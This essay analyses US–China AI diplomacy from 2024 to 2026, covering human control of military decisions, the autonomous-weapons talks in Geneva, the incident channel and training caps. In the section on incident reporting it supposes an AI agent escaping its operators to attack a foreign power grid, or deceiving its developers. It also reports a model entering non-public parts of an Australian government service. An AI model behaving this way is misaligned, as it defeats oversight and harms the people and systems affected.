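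After Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, both governments reported that the two presidents had affirmed the need to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. China still stands by this in public. *中美AI “拐点”？* ("A turning point for China and the US on AI?"), a 2026 report by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, repeats the commitment and adds that the leaders promised to develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

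The two presidents signed no treaty and may not even have struck a bargain. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue that each government already thought the restraint wise and did not make it conditional on the other's acceptance. In their view, the two sides negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

Earlier American policy supports the realists. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of every action critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The wording agreed with China in Lima covers only the decision, not the warnings and advice that lead up to it. After the year of negotiation that Jake Sullivan described, the United States accepted this narrower wording but gained a public commitment from China, which had not joined the 2022 promise.

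The next step was broader but less well documented. Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC about an understanding on military AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". He insisted that American laboratories must keep their lead over China, but said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition".

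Bessent's two phrases describe very different rules. Many warships carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles without waiting for an order, because a sailor would react too slowly. A rule on "any" military decision might forbid these guns, while a rule on "major" actions would not, though someone would have to define "major". The word "involved" is equally vague, since a general who approves an offensive is involved in it even if drones choose every target.

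The Chinese account does not settle these questions. In *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), the report by the state news agency Xinhua, Yang and Wang (2026) write that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times, but they mention no agreement on military decisions. Neither government appears to have published a text, so the understanding rests on Bessent's word. Xi's remark is consistent with what Bessent described, but Beijing could easily deny having promised anything about military operations. The two governments agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship, which could still include a written commitment.

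Washington tightened its chip controls in the same week, with new Commerce Department restrictions that were issued on 16 November and took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. The United States both eased and tightened its chip controls during the year while the talks on AI continued. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of China specialists, describes some easing before the May summit, including for Nvidia's H200 chip. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September the two sides kept chip controls out of the AI talks.

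| Meeting of Trump and Xi | What they agreed on AI | American chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May 2026 | To hold talks between the two governments | Eased for some chips in the months before |
| Washington, September 2026 | To set up an incident channel and hold another round of talks in November | Kept out of the AI talks |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | By Bessent's account, to keep humans involved in major military actions | Tightened three days earlier |

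Defenders of arms control can cite this record as an example of rivals agreeing on one danger while competing over everything else. A realist can reply that if, as Bessent says, the understanding has nothing to do with competition, then neither side gave up anything it was competing for.

Each government also has its own reasons to want the rule. CCTV recounts a CNN report that American forces prepared to board a merchant ship because an analyst's chatbot had wrongly identified its cargo as nuclear material. An officer found the mistake when reviewing the intelligence more closely just before the operation. Any navy would want that kind of human check, whatever its rivals did. But people were involved throughout and still nearly missed the error. The check may also become harder to keep, since the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a shift to "AI-first" warfare early in 2026.

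### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, a United Nations conference in Geneva ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. It was the seventh review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the agreement that contains the ban on blinding lasers. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. The legal news service Jurist reports that major military powers, including the United States and Russia, opposed a treaty mandate. The parties instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument, and put off deciding whether it would be legally binding.

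The United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate prohibitions. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing law of war already governs autonomous weapons. It also cited one of its earlier papers, in which it said that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Most governments taking part disagreed with Russia about the law. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) led the call for a binding protocol, arguing that the existing rules were not designed for automated targeting.

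Russia is right that the law of war applies to every weapon. An army may not attack civilians deliberately, whether a soldier or a machine picks the target. But the existing law is vague about the choices that matter most with autonomous weapons. A commander might send a drone to search an empty valley for ten minutes, or to search a farming district for six hours while refugees are on the move. The general duty to take precautions applies in both cases, but it doesn't set a maximum search time or area, or specify when a person must confirm the target. A protocol could set these rules, which would leave armies less freedom than they have now.

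Support for binding rules is broad but easy to overstate. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, from the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, counts 98 states in favour. Jurist describes the same 98 as either supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one, which is a weaker position. China is hard to place on either side. Since 2018 it has said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. Few real weapons would meet its definition, which requires, among other things, that nobody can stop the system once it has started.

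The American positions in Shenzhen and Geneva can be consistent, although they look contradictory. Under the Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent described it, a human must take part in launching a major operation. The states that want a treaty are mostly concerned with the later stage, when a weapon selects a particular person or vehicle. A president could order an attack by ten thousand autonomous drones that choose their own targets. The order would satisfy the Shenzhen understanding, but the attack is what the treaty's supporters want to forbid. The United States accepted human control over launching operations, which already exists, and resisted legal limits on target selection, where armies are trying to remove human control.

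Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate, and Stop Killer Robots called the new mandate diluted. If the drafting fails, states that support a ban on autonomous weapons could write their own treaty, as others did for landmines. In 1996 the parties to the same convention agreed on only modest limits for landmines, and the states that wanted a full ban wrote the Mine Ban Treaty outside it the following year. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons would have a stronger text and might stigmatize their use, but the armies most likely to use them would probably stay out.

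### Frontier training and the dialogue on risk

Neither Trump nor Xi has publicly proposed a cap on training. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that at Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control and cooperation on safety. But in September both men had rebuffed calls from inside the American technology industry to slow AI development, according to Al Jazeera's *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026). Xi's appeal for safety is therefore not an offer to stop training larger models.

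This counts against Dodge and Hochberg's view that Beijing is eager for strict AI arms control. China may want rules that restrain American companies more than its own, but it has not publicly asked for the rule that would restrain American companies most. Trump's position is at odds with the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which a state with a large lead should welcome a pause that preserves it. His worry about innovation suggests that the model leaves out the gains a country can get from faster AI development even if it is certain to finish first.

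The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI. In May, Bessent said the talks were possible because the United States was "in the lead" (CNBC, *U.S. can hold AI talks with China*, 2026). On 20 September, he proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each side warn the other about serious AI incidents. China's Commerce Ministry said the two countries had held their first AI dialogue during that month's trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). By the end of Xi's state visit to Washington a few days later, the leaders had agreed to set up the incident channel and hold the next round of the dialogue in November (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, though ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported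 no major breakthroughs at the summit overall.

It is unclear whether the November round took place. Bessent said in a speech that work on it had begun, according to Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026), a Russian state news report of 11 November. On 17 November the governments had not yet announced a date. A week later Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What the China–US AI dialogue should discuss next") still described the round as due that month. The channel's status is equally unclear. Kevin Rudd, the head of the Asia Society, told CCTV that he understood it was running by early October, but in November Bessent said the two countries were still setting it up.

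An incident channel needs its own rules. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the governments have not said who will staff it, which incidents they must report or what should happen after a warning. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November China–US AI dialogue will discuss"), a Chinese commentary that cites people close to the negotiations, calls for the two sides to define a major risk, set reporting deadlines and decide what happens if one of them fails to report. Deciding that last point would make reporting closer to an obligation.

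Governments would report some AI accidents even without a penalty for hiding them. Suppose that admitting an accident does a government 2 units of harm through embarrassment, and that a rival who mistook the accident for an attack would do it 100 units of harm. The government should then report whenever it sees more than a 2 per cent chance of such a mistake. The chance would be well above that if an AI agent escaped its operators and broke into a foreign power grid, but below it if an agent deceived its developers inside their own laboratory, although the rival's engineers might learn more from the second case. Governments are therefore likely to report incidents that could start a war, and very few of the ones that would help both sides understand the technology.

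Governments also depend on companies to tell them about AI incidents. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise, and the company did not apologise publicly until late September. The United States could not have warned Australia promptly unless OpenAI had first told US officials.

Supporters of the channel compare it to the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which the superpowers opened in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline limited no weapons, but in 1971 the two governments promised to notify each other of nuclear accidents, and in 1972 they agreed to the SALT I arms limits. That sequence is encouraging, but the superpowers might have reached SALT I without the hotline, because by 1972 satellites could count launchers and the Soviet Union had caught up.

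Experts disagree about how ambitious the AI dialogue between the United States and China should be. McGuire wants it to produce agreements that would constrain China's AI development somewhat and America's modestly. The analyst Paul Triolo hopes for shared red lines on matters such as cyber operations and autonomous escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander think that both expect too much. They propose that technical experts exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks, without either country making its precautions depend on the other's. They note that the previous attempt, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly because the United States sent technical experts and China sent mainly diplomats.

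Their plan for parallel action avoids most of the problems that realists raise. Because neither side has promised anything, neither can cheat, and neither has to compare its gains with the other's. But the plan can deliver only the precautions that each government would take alone. It cannot help in the case that matters most in the prisoner's dilemma, where each government would hold back only if the other did.

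Britain has proposed a more ambitious agreement. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The proposal as announced contains no cap on training. G20 declarations have no legal force, and both Washington and Beijing would have to agree to the wording.

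Independent checks would be the hardest part for the great powers to accept, because outsiders would see inside their laboratories. A milder option, safety tests before a model's release, looks more promising because each government could require the tests under its own law and let its own officials see the results. Bessent put such tests on the American agenda for the November talks, and Abiri argues in Caixin that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before release. Companies might lose some weeks on each model to testing, far less than they would lose under a cap.

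### The three rules and the conditions for deterrence

The three rules differ on every one of the conditions that let the threat of punishment restrain a state.

| | Human control of launches and major operations | Ban on autonomous weapons | Cap on frontier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gain from cheating** | Small while commanders distrust machines | Large when an enemy jams radio links | Possibly decisive |
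| **Visibility** | Almost none | Poor until someone captures a weapon | Good for the largest data centres |
| **Time to respond** | Very little once a machine has given the order | Probably months, as the weapons spread through an army | Months, and shrinking |
| **Who would punish** | The rival, by dropping the same restraint | Any enemy, by using such weapons too | The other AI power, by restarting or cutting off supplies |
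| **Response by early December 2026** | Accepted in words | No treaty mandate, two years of drafting | No cap under discussion in public |

The rule that humans must control nuclear launch fails nearly every test except the first. Suppose a rival had only a 5 per cent chance of discovering that a government had handed the decision to a machine. By the earlier formula, fear of punishment would deter that government only if it stood to gain less than one-nineteenth of what it would lose if caught. The rule survives because a leader who fears a false alarm would probably gain almost nothing by breaking it, or even lose.

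Armies are already tempted to break limits on autonomous weapons, and they can do so with a software update. Still, a breach would rarely be decisive. An enemy that discovered it could let its own drones choose targets too, so both sides would be in a repeated game with a credible punishment for cheating. But this punishment also ends the rule, because once both armies let their drones choose targets, they have little reason to go back during the war, and other armies will copy whatever worked.

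A training cap is the easiest of the three limits to observe and the most dangerous if it fails. In Gan's model, a pause can hold for a while only if both governments pay for monitoring. Trump and Xi have not yet begun to debate that monitoring.

### What the events of 2024 to 2026 can decide

The great powers accepted human control in general terms, delayed a binding rule on weapons their armies want, and offered nothing on the technology they think will make them powerful. Realists who expect states to accept only painless rules predicted this well. Events also fit Mearsheimer's expectation of separate, competing orders. In November the United States signed a pact on AI supply chains with nine countries. Asked about it, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman objected to "closed and exclusive" circles, as Zeng (2026) reports in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*.

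But critics who think that rules hold when states gain nothing by cheating would have predicted nearly the same pattern, because the rule that offers the smallest gain from cheating also requires the smallest sacrifice. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that this pattern had a 90 per cent chance of appearing if the realists were right and an 80 per cent chance if the critics were. Someone who had thought the two theories equally likely should now think the realist one only slightly more likely, at 53 per cent.

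The events count against some stronger claims. The prediction that the two countries would agree to nothing was wrong in 2024, and the 2026 talks make it look worse. It was also wrong to expect that warnings of catastrophe would by now have led the great powers to negotiate training limits. Even the heads of leading AI companies have issued such warnings, and both presidents have dismissed the suggestion to slow down.

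Of the critics' explanations, fear of undetected cheating fits the record less well than reluctance to accept what the rule itself requires. Human control of launch did best and the training cap did worst, the reverse of what we would expect if states preferred rules whose violations are easy to see. The order does match how much each rule would require states to give up, although with only three rules, a random ordering would match it a sixth of the time. The reasons governments gave also support this explanation. Trump spoke of innovation, and the United States argued in Geneva for voluntary norms. Better inspection would not answer either objection. But governments may give polite reasons in public, or see no point in discussing how to check a rule they don't want.

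A better test would be a rule that requires a state to give something up. If the action plan defined "major military actions" in a way that forced either army to change a system it already uses, realists would have to explain why. They would also have to explain why if the two governments agreed on a real penalty for hiding an AI incident, as the Chinese commentary proposes. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
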